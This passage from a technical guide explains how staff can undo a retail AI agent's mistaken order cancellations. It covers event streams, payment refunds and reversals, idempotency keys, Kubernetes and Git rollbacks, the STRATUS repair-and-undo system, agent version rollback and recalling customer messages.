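The warehouse's program can prevent this by saving each event's identifier in the same database transaction as the event's effects, and ignoring any event whose identifier it has already saved. It needs such protection anyway, because standard SQS queues can deliver a message twice without any rewind, according to AWS's *Setting Visibility Timeout in Amazon SQS*. Kafka's "exactly-once" guarantee by itself covers only programs that read from Kafka and write their results back to Kafka. Extending it to other systems generally requires support from those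 systems.

Rewinding is a good repair for a program whose output staff can discard and rebuild, such as the one that produces the sales report. Staff could load a copy of the report from before the agent's run, move the program to the offset that matches that copy, and let it read forward while skipping the 420 wrong events. The new report would include all the legitimate sales since then. If the program saves event identifiers to avoid duplicates, staff have to restore that list to the same moment, or the program will ignore every event it has already seen. As with a recovered copy of a database, they also have to switch off anything the program sends out.

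### Tombstones and compaction

Kafka can also remove old messages by key. On a topic that uses compaction, it keeps at least the latest message for each key and gradually deletes older ones. In the documentation's example, a user changes their email address several times, and only the latest address has to remain. A message with a key and no content, called a tombstone, causes Kafka to delete all earlier messages with that key. By default, the tombstone itself becomes eligible for removal after 24 hours.

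A tombstone would be a poor way to withdraw the cancellation of order 3172. If the key is the order number, the tombstone would also remove the original order and any change of address, and consumers would probably treat the order as deleted. It would not remove anything from the warehouse's own database. Compaction runs in the background and skips the newest part of the log, so a consumer could still read the wrong cancellation for a while. A consumer that falls more than 24 hours behind could miss the tombstone and keep data that other consumers have deleted.

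Kafka's compaction may also delete the agent's original event once staff publish a correction with the same key, so they should first save a copy as evidence.

### Withdrawing an event before anyone reads it

The transactional outbox gives staff a chance to withdraw an event before it reaches any queue or log. Developers mainly use it to solve a different problem. If a program changes an order and then publishes an event, a crash between the two steps leaves the order cancelled and the warehouse uninformed. With an outbox, the program writes the event to a table in the same database, in the same transaction as the change:

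```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE orders
SET status = 'cancelled', version = version + 1
WHERE id = 3172;
INSERT INTO outbox (event_id, order_id, type, publish_after)
VALUES (71905, 3172, 'order cancelled', now() + interval '15 minutes');
COMMIT;
```

The database saves both or neither. A separate program, the relay, looks for rows that are due, publishes each one and then deletes it from the table. If the relay crashes after publishing but before deleting, it will publish the event again, which is another reason for consumers to recognise duplicates.

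Until the relay publishes the event, staff can restore the order and delete the outbox row in one transaction, and the warehouse never receives the event. The relay has to lock each row while it works so that staff can't delete a row it is about to publish. If their command deletes no row, the event has already gone out and needs a correction. Deleting the row doesn't help if the relay reads the database's log instead of the table, because the log still contains the original insertion.

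Many relays publish within about a second, which leaves too little time to withdraw a message. The 15 minutes in this example are a deliberate delay, and even that would not have been enough for the retailer, whose staff noticed the mistake after three hours. Holding every cancellation for longer than that would cause other errors, because the warehouse would keep packing orders that customers had cancelled.

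A short delay works better with an automatic limit. At the agent's rate of 15 cancellations a minute, 225 events would have collected in the outbox before the relay published any. A rule that stops the relay when more than 50 cancellations are waiting would have taken effect in the fourth minute, while all the events were still in the retailer's database.

Kafka's transactions offer a more limited way to hold events back. A producer can send a group of messages and then abort the transaction, but consumers will still receive the messages unless their developers have chosen the "read committed" setting. The transaction also doesn't include the order table, so aborting it would leave the orders cancelled.

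## Undoing payments

The warehouse will pack the wrongly cancelled orders again when it receives the corrected events, but the agent has already refunded each customer $80. Unless staff deal with the refunds before the parcels leave, the retailer will send out goods that nobody has paid for. What staff can do depends on the payment method and how far the refund has been processed.

### From authorisation to settlement

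A card payment has four stages. At authorisation, the customer's bank approves the payment and sets the money aside. At capture, the shop claims that money, either immediately or when it ships the goods. During clearing, the customer's bank and the shop's bank exchange the payment details through the card network, and at settlement the money moves between them.

| Stage | How to undo the payment | What the customer sees |
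|---|---|---|
| Authorisation only | The shop cancels the payment and the bank releases the money | The pending amount disappears |
| Recent capture | The shop issues a refund, which may go through as a reversal | The charge drops off the statement |
| Settlement | The shop refunds all or part of the amount | The charge stays, and a credit appears later |
| Settlement, and the customer objects | The customer disputes the charge through their bank | Usually a credit, which the bank can take back if the shop wins |

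According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, shops using this large payment processor can cancel a payment before capture at no cost, but can only refund it once it has succeeded. Other processors also have a "void" request, which usually cancels a payment that has not settled. Checkout.com's *Idempotency* (2025), for example, lists voids and refunds as separate requests.

In a dispute, the customer's bank claims the money back from the shop, which can contest the claim with evidence. The process exists for customers, so a shop can't use it to recover a refund it sent by mistake.

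An agent's mistake is easiest to undo before capture, while the customer's bank is only holding the money. Stripe recommends separating authorisation from capture for businesses that refund many payments soon after taking them. This would also give staff time to check an agent's charges. But banks hold the money only for a limited time, often about a week, so this would not suit orders that are already more than 15 days late.

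### Who can reverse a payment

The rules differ more between payment methods than between processors.

| Method | Who can start a reversal | Grounds | Deadline | Does the other side have to agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card refund | The shop | Any | Depends on the processor | No |
| Card dispute | The customer, through their bank | Reasons set by the card network, such as fraud or missing goods | Commonly about 120 days | No, but the shop can contest it |
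| US bank debit or credit (ACH) | Whoever started the payment, or their bank | Listed errors only | Five banking days after settlement | No, but the other bank may send the reversal back |
| Instant payment or wire transfer | The sender can ask their bank to request a return | Any | Varies | Generally yes, once the recipient's bank has accepted the payment |

Wires and instant payments are the hardest to undo because they are generally final once accepted. The sender's bank can ask for the money back but usually can't force its return.

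US banks use the ACH network for payroll, bills and other transfers between accounts. Nacha, which writes the network's rules, allows reversals only for specific errors. Its *Reversals and Enforcement* lists these as duplicates, payments to the wrong recipient or for the wrong amount, debits dated too early, credits dated too late, and certain payroll credits when an employee leaves.

If an agent runs a company's payroll twice, the second set of payments is a duplicate, and the company has five banking days from settlement to reverse it. According to Stockman Bank's *Reversals*, the company must notify the employees but does not need their authorisation, and it must send the reversal within 24 hours of discovering the error. However, Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024) says that the recipient's bank has no obligation to process a reversal and may return it for insufficient funds.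 If an employee has already spent the extra pay, the company has to ask them to repay it.

If the agent had instead added a zero to every payment in the payroll file, the company couldn't take back only the excess. It would have to reverse each payment in full and send a file with the correct payments along with the reversals.

None of the grounds on Nacha's list seems to fit the retailer's mistake, which was the decision to pay. If the agent had sent its refunds as ACH credits, each would have gone to the intended customer, in the intended amount and on the intended day.

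Sending reversals anyway would be risky. A consumer has up to 60 days to have an improper reversal returned. Nacha's rules define an "egregious violation" as a wilful or reckless one involving at least 500 entries, or several entries totalling at least $500,000. The most serious class of violation can bring a fine of up to $500,000. A program that reversed all 600 refunds without checking the grounds would exceed the 500-entry threshold, though Nacha's enforcement panel would still have to decide whether the company had been reckless.

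The retailer's bank could instead ask for the money back. According to Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* (2024), a sending bank may request a return for any reason. The other bank can refuse, but it must reply within 10 banking days. This requirement took effect on 1 April 2025, according to Nacha's *ACH Operations Bulletin #1-2024* (2024).

### Why a refund does not erase a payment

A refund is usually a second transaction in the opposite direction, and refunding an $80 payment in full does not always leave the shop and the customer as they were before the payment.

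Stripe keeps its processing fee when the retailer refunds a payment. If the fee is 3%, the retailer loses $2.40 on each refunded sale and pays another $2.40 if the customer buys again. For the 360 settled refunds in the example, the second set of fees would come to $864.

Customers who pay in another currency can lose money too. Suppose $80 costs a customer €72 on the day of the order. The refund is worth €70 when it arrives, and the new charge costs €73. The customer has paid €75 for the same goods, even though every transaction was for $80.

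The retailer's accounts need separate entries for the sale, the refund and any new charge. A retailer that records its sales with Stripe's tax software has to record refunds there too. Depending on the country, it may also have to issue a credit note, a document that cancels all or part of an invoice. If the sale was in March and the mistaken refund in April, the two may belong to different tax periods.

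Refunds are also slow. Stripe says the customer will see the credit about 5 to 10 business days later, depending on the bank, but a new charge can reduce their available balance within seconds. If the retailer charged a customer again on the day of the refund, the customer could be $160 out of pocket for up to two weeks.

An early refund that goes through as a reversal avoids most of this, because the original charge disappears from the customer's statement and no separate credit appears. Stripe doesn't withhold fees for reversals.

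### Cancelling a mistaken refund

Sixty of the retailer's mistaken refunds ($4,800) can still be cancelled. Stripe allows this only for some card refunds, and only for a period that its *Canceling a refund* describes just as "a very short window". Refunds processed as reversals can't be cancelled, but the retailer's probably weren't reversals, because its customers paid well before the agent refunded them.

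The cancellation also has to go through the Dashboard, Stripe's web interface for shops. According to Stripe's *Cancel a refund*, a program can cancel a refund only while Stripe is waiting for the customer to do something. This can happen with bank transfers, where Stripe sometimes has to email the customer for account details (Stripe, *Refund bank transfer payments*), but not with cards. A program could issue 600 card refunds in 40 minutes, but a person would have to cancel them by hand. At a minute each, 60 cancellations would take an hour, and some of the windows might close in the meantime.

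Staff should therefore start cancelling a refund as soon as they know it was wrong, even if they haven't decided what to do with the order. If the goods turn out to have gone to another buyer, the retailer can refund the customer again. If staff miss the cancellation window, they need the customer's help to get the money back.

Stripe also holds a card refund as pending if the shop's available balance can't cover it, until the balance is large enough. The agent's $48,000 of refunds could have emptied the retailer's balance and left some refunds pending, and money from new sales would then pay for these mistaken refunds. Staff should look for pending refunds early and ask the processor whether it can still stop them.

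After a successful cancellation, the refund's status changes to "canceled" and the money returns to the retailer's balance. Staff should check both for each refund. Depending on the shop's settings, Stripe may also have emailed the customer about the refund, so any correction has to account for that email.

### Asking the customer to pay again

The other 360 mistaken refunds ($28,800) have settled. When a shop can no longer cancel a refund, Stripe advises creating a new charge and points the shop to payment links, which let customers make the payment themselves.

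The retailer may still have these customers' card details, and a program could charge all 360 cards within minutes. Whether the retailer has permission to do so depends on what each customer agreed to when they saved the card. A customer who agreed to pay for an order has not clearly agreed to be charged again after the retailer has cancelled and refunded it. If the customer disputes the charge, the retailer could lose the $80 and usually has to pay a dispute fee.

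A payment link avoids the problem because the customer chooses whether to pay. Some customers will no longer want the product because they have since bought it elsewhere.

The retailer can avoid a $28,800 loss without recovering the full amount. A customer who declines to pay keeps the refund, but the retailer keeps the goods and loses only the sale and a processing fee. It loses the full $80 only if it ships the order anyway, so staff should hold the restored orders until the customers have paid. If 270 of the 360 customers pay, the retailer recovers $21,600 and can cancel the other 90 orders again. It should not request payment for any of the 40 orders whose goods have gone until it has found replacement stock.

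The retailer would be worse off if the agent had refunded orders after delivery, because those customers would have both the goods and the money. The retailer might have a legal claim against them, but pursuing each customer for $80 would probably cost more than it recovered.

Before sending a link, staff should check that the refund reached the customer. A refund can fail, for example because the customer has closed the account. The original $80 then goes back to the shop, which can take up to 30 days, and a new payment would charge the customer twice. With bank debits, the customer may instead receive the money twice if the shop issues a refund while the customer's bank is also reversing the payment after a complaint.

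### How a retry charges a customer twice

Suppose a customer has agreed that the retailer may charge the saved card again for order 3172. The charge could go wrong as follows:

1. The retailer's program asks the processor to charge $80.
2. The processor charges the card, but the connection breaks before the confirmation arrives.
3. The program has no way to tell whether the charge succeeded, so it sends the request again.
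4. The processor treats this as a new request and charges another $80.

An idempotency key prevents the second charge, provided the program sends the same key both times and the processor still has it on record.

| Second request | What the processor does | Total charged |
|---|---|---|
| One minute later, without a key | Charges the card again | $160 |
| One minute later, with the same key | Returns the saved result of the first request | $80 |
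| Two days later, with the same key, after the processor has deleted it | Charges the card again | $160 |
| One minute later, with a new key from a restarted agent | Charges the card again | $160 |

The time limit varies widely. Chargebee, a billing company, recognises a repeated request for only 30 minutes. Checkout.com's keys expire after 24 hours by default, and those of Lead Bank, a US bank, after 48 hours. A program that fails in the evening and retries a payment the next morning could therefore be safe with one company but charge the customer twice with another.

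Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to retry an unresolved request only within the first 24 hours, using the same key and details. After that, they should find out what happened to the first request before trying again with either the old key or a new one. This is easier if the program attached the order number to the charge, because staff can search for that number. Developers also need to check what happened after a general server error, since Stripe may have carried out the charge before the error occurred.

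#### Keys for an agent's tool calls

Agents can easily bypass this protection. Stripe's software libraries can create a key and reuse it when they retry automatically, but an agent that receives an error may call the tool again. If the tool makes a random key for each call, the second request will have a different key. Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can cause the same problem.

The tool's ordinary code, not the model, should therefore create the key. It could build the key from the order number and the purpose, such as `recharge-3172`, and save it before the first attempt. Any later call for the same purpose would then use the same key, even after a restart. The order number alone would not be enough, because an order can have several legitimate payments and refunds.

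If the agent changes the amount on its second attempt, Stripe returns an error because the details no longer match the idempotency key. This is safe as long as nothing responds to the error by making a new key.

A fixed key can also block a legitimate attempt. Stripe's main API repeats saved errors, so a card that had too little money in the morning would appear to fail again in the afternoon, even if the customer had since added money. Once staff have confirmed that the first charge failed, they can try again with a new key, such as `recharge-3172-2`. Stripe's *API v2 overview* describes a newer system that recognises keys for 30 days and retries failed requests, but most of Stripe's functions still use the older one.

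Stripe also does not let the refunds on a charge add up to more than the original amount, so a second full refund of an $80 charge would fail. But a $20 partial refund of the same charge could go out four times.

### What agent-payment protocols cover

Several companies have published protocols for agents that shop for customers. These protocols matter when a customer's agent buys the wrong thing and somebody has to show what the customer authorised. They would not have governed the refunds made by the retailer's agent, because that agent works for the seller.

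The most detailed of these is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 and later donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. A checkout mandate covers the purchase, and a payment mandate covers the money. The user can approve a specific purchase or set conditions under which the agent may buy something later without asking. These can include permitted shops, a price range and a total budget.

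According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, an agent that has used a mandate must not create an overlapping one until a receipt shows that the first attempt failed. If no receipt arrives, the agent has to wait or find out what happened. The documentation suggests that ordinary code, not the language model, should check each mandate before signing it. To follow the rule after a restart, that code would need a saved record of the mandates it has already signed.

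In a dispute, the mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what the user approved and what the shop agreed to sell. AP2 leaves the dispute procedure to others and does not define a way to request a refund.

The evidence may not help a customer whose agent made a poor choice within its limits. Suppose a user authorises an agent to buy red or blue shoes for up to $200, expecting it to know they prefer blue. If the agent buys the red ones, the mandate supports the shop. The user would have to rely on the shop's returns policy, which can at least be part of the signed purchase details. The details in AP2's sample purchase include "30-day returns".

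A signed record also can't show that the shop delivered what it promised. *ADRP* (stone, 2026), a proposal for resolving disputes between agents, starts from this problem, arguing that valid cryptographic proof of a transaction does not mean that both sides have met their obligations. It is an individual draft from April 2026, not an adopted standard.

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which is compatible with AP2, does record refunds. Its *Order Capability* classes refunds, returns, cancellations and disputes as "adjustments" to an order. Shops should preferably add a new adjustment rather than change earlier ones, as accountants do. A mistaken $80 refund could then appear as −$80, followed by +$80 when the customer pays again.

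An agent using UCP can tell its user that a refund has gone through, but the user would normally go to the shop's website to request one. UCP defines a permission for managing cancellations and returns, but the only operation on its order page retrieves the order, including any recorded refunds. Shopify's *Order MCP*, which implements that part of UCP, likewise gives agents a single tool, for reading an order's current state.

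The Agentic Commerce Protocol lets an agent cancel a checkout, but the shop takes the payment through its own processor and remains the seller, so the shop handles refunds. According to Stripe, the shop can report refunds to the agent through automatic order updates.

Mastercard's *Level 3 Agentic Commerce* includes a permission for agents to start returns and refunds, separate from the permission to view them. Mastercard rates starting them as "High" risk, the same as completing a purchase. The retailer could similarly separate its own agent's permissions, letting it cancel late orders but requiring an employee to approve the refunds once they exceed a daily limit.

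## Undoing software deployments and infrastructure changes

The retailer's agent also deployed a configuration that set the live threshold for late orders to 5 days. Staff can change it back to 15 in a few minutes, and programs that read the setting will then stop treating orders as late too early. Restoring the setting doesn't reverse any of the 420 wrong cancellations, because their effects have already reached the order table, the warehouse, the bank accounts and the mailboxes.

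Staff should still change the 5-day limit before they restore the orders, or a program that uses it could cancel them again. They should also check what other programs did during the hours when the limit was wrong. For instance, the website might have shown a cancellation warning to customers whose orders were 6 days late.

### What an earlier version brings back

Development teams usually keep earlier versions of their software so they can redeploy one if a new version is faulty. Redeploying changes which program runs from then on, but it doesn't undo what the faulty version did. That can include changes to a database's schema (its arrangement of tables and columns).

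| What remains | Example | What staff have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Data the faulty version wrote | Prices saved without tax | Find and correct the affected rows |
| A changed schema | A column that the old program needs has a new name | Change the schema back or adapt the old program |
| Cached copies | Browsers keep a faulty script for 24 hours | Clear the caches or publish the script under a new name |
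| Deleted resources | A folder of product photos that the new version did not use | Recreate the folder and recover the photos from a backup |
| Exposed credentials | A password on a public web page | Revoke the password and check whether anyone has used it |
| Programs that customers have downloaded | A phone app with the same fault | Publish an update and wait for customers to install it |

The exposed password is the most urgent of these. Redeploying the old web page hides the password but doesn't stop anyone who has copied it from using it.

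Phone apps take the longest to roll back. A phone generally won't replace an app with a lower-numbered version, so the developers have to publish the old code under a new number. Some customers may not install it for months, and the company's servers have to handle requests from the faulty app until they do.

Caches can also make the rollback fail. If the faulty version cached data in a new format, the old version may crash when it reads that data.

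### What the Kubernetes undo command reverts

Kubernetes is a widely used system for running programs across many servers. A developer describes the desired result in an object called a Deployment, and Kubernetes changes the running system until it matches. The Deployment contains the number of copies to run and a template that specifies the program's version and settings.

The command `kubectl rollout undo` returns a Deployment to an earlier revision. According to the official Kubernetes documentation page *Deployments*, the system records a new revision only when the Pod template changes, and a rollback restores only that template. If an agent deployed a faulty version and also cut the number of copies from 10 to 2, the command would restore the old version but leave only 2 copies running.

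The command would restore the retailer's threshold if the threshold is stored in the template. But many teams keep settings in a separate object, and changing that object doesn't create a revision. In that case, the command would leave the threshold at 5 days and replace the current program with an older one that had nothing to do with the mistake.

By default, the command goes back one revision, which may not be far enough. If an agent tries to fix a faulty version by deploying another faulty one, going back one revision restores the first faulty version. Staff can choose a specific revision instead, and Kubernetes' *kubectl rollout undo* describes a dry-run option for checking the command before running it.

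A rollback also creates a new revision. In the documentation's example, going from revision 3 back to revision 2 produces revision 4, which has the same template as revision 2. Running the default rollback command again would then bring back the faulty revision 3.

Kubernetes keeps 10 old revisions by default. An agent that deployed 11 different faulty versions in one run would push the last good version out of the history if each faulty version started up normally.

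The rollback is usually gradual. By default, Kubernetes keeps at least 75% of the desired copies running during an update and allows at most 125%, so a program with four copies would have between three and five. The faulty version can therefore keep handling some requests until the rollback finishes.

Staff also have to decide whether a rollback is necessary. Kubernetes marks an update complete when all copies of the program are up to date and available, even if the program has the wrong threshold. If an update stalls, Kubernetes reports the problem but does not roll back automatically.

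### Changing a schema in stages

Suppose the retailer's order table has a column called `delay`. An agent renames it to `days_late` and deploys a new version of the order program that uses the new name. The new version is faulty, so staff redeploy the old one. The old version queries `delay`, gets an error and can't process orders.

Staff could rename the column back, which is quick and loses no data. But both versions of the program run at the same time during a gradual rollback, so one will fail whichever name the column has. The agent's original update had the same problem. LearnKube, a Kubernetes training company, notes that an update without downtime requires the new version's interface to be compatible with the previous one. A table that both versions use must also be compatible with both.

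A safer method is to add the new column, move the program over to it and remove the old column last.

| Step | Change | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add an empty column, `days_late` | Remove the column |
| 2 | Deploy a version that reads `delay` and writes to both columns | Redeploy the original version |
| 3 | Copy the existing values from `delay` to `days_late` | Nothing to undo, because no program reads the new column yet |
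| 4 | Deploy a version that reads `days_late` and still writes to both columns | Redeploy the version from step 2 |
| 5 | Deploy a version that uses only `days_late` | Redeploy the version from step 4 and copy the newer values to `delay` |
| 6 | Remove `delay` | Rebuild the column from other data or a backup |

The new column, `days_late`, has to accept empty values at first because the original program won't fill it in. Staff should start copying values from `delay` only when every instance of the original program has stopped, since those instances write only to `delay`. If staff go back from step 2 to the original version, `days_late` will fall out of date, and they will have to copy the values again before their next attempt.

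Removing the old column is the only step that destroys data. In a simple rename, staff could rebuild `delay` from `days_late`. But if the new column held the delay in whole weeks, orders that were 8 and 13 days late would both have the value 1, and staff would need a backup to tell them apart. Keeping the old column for a few more weeks has few drawbacks, and a company can give an agent permission to add columns without letting it remove them.

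### Recreating infrastructure from a file

Many companies also use configuration files to list the servers, databases and networks they want. A program compares the file with what exists, then creates, changes or deletes resources to match. Staff can then undo a change by applying an older file.

This works well for a server that holds no data of its own. But suppose an agent removes the order database from the file, and the program deletes the database. When staff reapply the old file, the program creates a database with the same name, size and settings, but no orders. The program may still report success, because the file never contained the orders.

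If the order program connects to an empty database, creates new tables and starts numbering orders from 1, new orders will have the same numbers as old ones, and staff won't be able to load the backup without sorting out the duplicates. They should keep the program disconnected until they have recovered the data. The backup also has to be somewhere the deletion couldn't reach, which was a problem for PocketOS when its volume disappeared.

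Reapplying an old file can also erase later changes. In an example from the Kubernetes documentation, someone changes the number of copies by hand, then applies a file with a different number, which overwrites the manual change. If an employee had gone from 3 copies to 10 for a busy sale, reapplying last week's file could cut the number back to 3 during the sale.

| What the agent changed | Kubernetes undo command | Reapplying the old file |
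|---|---|---|
| Program version | Restores it | Restores it |
| Number of copies | Leaves it as it is | Resets it to the number in the file, even if a colleague has since changed it |
| Settings in a separate object | Leaves them as they are | Restores them if the file includes them |
| A deleted database | Does nothing | Creates an empty one if the file includes it |
| Rows in a database | Does nothing | Does nothing |

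Some companies keep these files in Git and have a controller reapply them automatically. If someone then rolls back a deployment by hand, the controller may put the faulty version back. Plural's *kubectl rollout undo deployment*, a guide from a company that sells Kubernetes management software, recommends making the same rollback in Git or pausing the controller.

### Undoing an agent's change in Git

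Two of Git's undo problems came up in the discussion of files. In both, Waghmare and Sufi used the documented undo, a "soft reset", which moves the current branch, or line of work, back by one version.

The reset worked even when a file contained edits that were not in the saved version. But if a colleague had saved a version after the agent did, the reset removed the colleague's version instead of the agent's.

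| | Versions on the branch, oldest first |
|---|---|
| Before the undo | Original, agent's, colleague's |
| After the undo | Original, agent's |
| Intended result | Original, colleague's |

The command counts back from the latest version, regardless of who saved it. Checking the latest version first prevents this error, but someone still has to remove the agent's change. Git's usual command for this is `git revert`, which adds a new version that reverses an earlier one and leaves later versions in place. Like a three-way merge, it may need a person's help if the colleague edited the same lines. The experiment did not cover `git revert`.

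The other problem was the lost record of an unfinished merge. Git keeps this record in marker files, which identify the other branch and contain the message for the merge commit. Without these files, the developer's next commit would be an ordinary one with no link to the other branch. Git would then have no record that the two branches had been combined, so a later merge could raise the same conflicts again.

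Another test involved the staging area, where developers collect changes for their next saved version. If a developer adds a file there and then keeps editing it, the staging area and the disk hold different versions. After the agent's tool cleared the staging area, adding the file again staged the newer version instead of the earlier one. The file on disk was unharmed, but the developer's selection of changes was lost.

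The draft registry labels the tool that saves versions as R1, or restorable. These results suggest that the label holds for this undo method only if the agent's version is still the latest and no merge was in progress. The results cover only two texts per scenario, so they don't show how often either condition fails in practice.

A reset on one computer also doesn't change copies elsewhere. If the agent's version contained a password and a colleague has already downloaded it, the company still has to replace the password. `git revert` wouldn't remove the password either, because it leaves the agent's version in the project's history.

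### How STRATUS undoes failed repairs

Agents can also repair infrastructure, and a repair that makes things worse may need to be undone. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs cloud services without human help. One agent detects a failure, another diagnoses it, a third tries to repair it, and a fourth undoes repairs that fail.

The system measures how bad the situation is with a severity score:

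severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service commitments + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are positive numbers. If they were 1, 2 and 3, for example, a service with four alerts, one broken commitment and two unhealthy machines would have a severity of 4 + 2 + 6 = 12. A complete outage has infinite severity.

Each attempted repair has three steps:

1. The repair agent records the current state and severity.
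2. It runs up to 20 commands.
3. If the severity is the same or lower at the end, the changes stay. If it is higher, the undo agent reverses them.

Severity may rise temporarily during a repair. In one of the paper's examples, the agent moves programs off a machine and severity rises from 12 to 18, then falls to 9, so the changes stay. In another, the agent installs a faulty version of a program and severity rises from 15 to 30, so the undo agent restores the earlier state and severity returns to 15.

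#### The stack of actions

To make this possible, STRATUS keeps a stack, a list from which a program removes the newest entry first. For each action, it saves the command, the type of object it changed and the object's state. To undo a failed repair, the undo agent works back through the stack and has Kubernetes restore each saved state. It changes only the objects that the repair touched.

When a repair changes the same object twice, the undo agent reverses the latest change first. If the agent replaces version A of a program with B and then B with C, the undo agent restores B and then A. In the opposite order, it would end with B instead of the original, A.

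#### Limits on what the agents may do

The stack is useful only if every action on it can be undone, so STRATUS rejects actions that can't be. It can also replace a destructive action with a reversible one, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access, and only one agent can make changes at a time.

STRATUS also blocks certain commands. Agents can't delete a namespace, which is a group of Kubernetes objects, and they can't chain commands together, because a single command is much easier to check than an arbitrary combination. It also blocks commands that open an interactive session, since an agent would wait there indefinitely. Without these limits, 10.5% of the commands from the GPT-4o version would have left the system hanging.

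*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) proposes a stricter approach for a similar purpose. Its agents can express only seven types of action, and separate software checks each plan before it runs. If a plan fails the check, the software returns the rule it broke, and the agent gets up to three attempts. A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones because nobody has to anticipate every dangerous command. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their own rules may miss some destructive actions.

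#### What the guarantee covers

Chen and colleagues prove that a series of completed or undone repairs can't leave severity above its initial level, because each repair either finishes with severity no higher than before or returns the system to its state before that repair. The proof assumes that the undo restores the earlier state exactly and that no other agent makes changes at the same time.

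Both assumptions can fail. The STRATUS paper acknowledges that exact undo is difficult for data inside applications and interactions with outside systems. The one-writer restriction applies to STRATUS's own agents, so an engineer could still change an object by hand during a repair, and restoring the recorded state could erase that change. The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens during a repair. If the service got worse, customers would notice even if the undo agent restored it ten minutes later.

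The severity score's more basic limitation is that it would have missed the retailer's mistake. Cancelling 600 orders triggers no alerts, breaks no service commitments and leaves every machine healthy, so severity would not have risen and STRATUS's rule would have kept the cancellations. A company could add a business measure to the score, such as cancellations per hour, but someone would have to choose it before the mistake.

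#### Test results

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two collections of simulated cloud failures, AIOpsLab and ITBench. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, STRATUS repaired 9 of 13 failures in AIOpsLab, while the best of the other agents repaired 6. In ITBench, it repaired 9 of 18, or 50%, compared with 9.2% for that benchmark's own agent. With two weaker models, it repaired only 3 of the 13 AIOpsLab failures.

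The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| Version, with GPT-4o | AIOpsLab failures repaired | ITBench failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 9 of 13 | 9 of 18 |
| Retries without undoing the failed attempt | 3 of 13 | 9 of 18 |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 2 of 18 |

Undo made a large difference in AIOpsLab, where a failed repair often left the service harder to fix, but it made no difference in ITBench. The researchers found that restarting the failed programs cleared the alerts in eight of the ITBench problems, because the simulated fault did not return after a restart. They note that a restart might not fix a real fault, such as a wrong setting. The tests counted repaired failures and did not measure how accurately undo restored the earlier state.

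The full system was also slower and more expensive, averaging about 13.5 minutes and $0.88 per AIOpsLab problem, compared with under 4 minutes and $0.21 for the best of the other agents. Much of that time and money went on retries, which are useful only when the service can tolerate the delay.

Kang and colleagues object that people can check how STRATUS would undo an agent's actions only after the agent has acted, because the stack records actions as they happen. Combining the stack with the search that their own program runs in advance would be sensible, but neither paper tests this. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, includes this kind of rollback among its practices for agent applications, and notes that the evidence for these practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

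### Rolling back the agent itself

Sometimes the faulty deployment is a new version of the agent itself. A change to its instructions, the tools it may use or the limits on its decisions can cause as much trouble as a change to the code. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends saving a version of all of them whenever one changes.

The guide advises teams to choose a baseline version they know works well and roll back to it, because the previous version may have been in use for only an hour. It suggests that a rollback should take less than five minutes and that teams should rehearse it every three months.

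It also recommends giving a new version only 5% to 10% of the work at first. If the retailer's wrong limit had come with a new version of the agent that handled 5% of the late orders, that version would have cancelled about 30 orders, 21 of them wrongly, instead of 600.

An earlier version of an agent may no longer work if something it depends on is gone. DigitalOcean's *How to Rollback to a Previous Version of Agents* explains that the hosting company's customers can return to an earlier version only if its knowledge bases (collections of documents the agent searches), guardrails, and connections to other agents and functions are still available. A customer that deletes an old knowledge base to save money can no longer roll back to any version that used it.

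Even if the knowledge base is still available, somebody may have edited its documents since the earlier version of the agent was in use. The restored agent could then read the new text with its old instructions, so teams that want to reproduce the earlier behaviour need to save versions of the documents too. The same applies to the language model, which its supplier may have withdrawn or updated.

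Restoring the agent's configuration also does not change its memory store or any trained weights. If the retailer restored last month's instructions and tool permissions, the agent would still read the memory entry with the 5-day limit and could cancel the same orders again.

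## Correcting messages sent to customers

Staff have restored the threshold to 15 days, but 420 customers still have an email saying the retailer has cancelled their order. A message like this leaves a stored copy, changes what the recipient believes, and can lead them to act on that belief. The customer who placed order 3172 has the email, thinks the order is cancelled, and may have bought the same product elsewhere for $95.

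Software can sometimes delete the customer's copy of a message, but correcting what the customer believes requires another message. Neither step gets the $95 back. The undo functions in email and chat products affect only the copy.

### Holding a message back

Gmail users can set the "Undo Send" button to work for 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds after they click "Send", according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*. The University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* states that the email can't be recalled after that. Thirty seconds can be enough for someone who notices a wrong attachment right away, but the retailer's staff needed three hours.

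Twilio, which delivers messages for other businesses, lets a program schedule a text or WhatsApp message between 15 minutes and 35 days ahead. Twilio's *Message Scheduling* tells developers to save each scheduled message's identifier, because they need it to cancel the message. They can cancel only while the message's status is "scheduled". Once the status is "queued" or "sent", Twilio's *This message cannot be canceled* advises sending a new message instead.

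If a request to schedule a message leaves out the identifier of the Messaging Service (the group of sender numbers to use), Twilio ignores the schedule and sends the message immediately. The agent's tool should therefore check that Twilio's response has the status "scheduled".

The retailer could hold emails back in the same way, in its own outbox table. A four-hour delay would do less harm than it would for the warehouse's events, because a customer loses little by hearing about a correct cancellation in the afternoon instead of the morning. All 600 emails would still have been waiting when staff found the mistake, and they could have dropped 420 and sent the other 180. But if they found it three hours after the 40-minute run ended, they would have had only 20 minutes before the first email was due, so they would have needed a way to pause the whole batch before sorting it. A long delay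 doesn't suit urgent messages such as login codes or fraud warnings.

### Recalling and deleting messages

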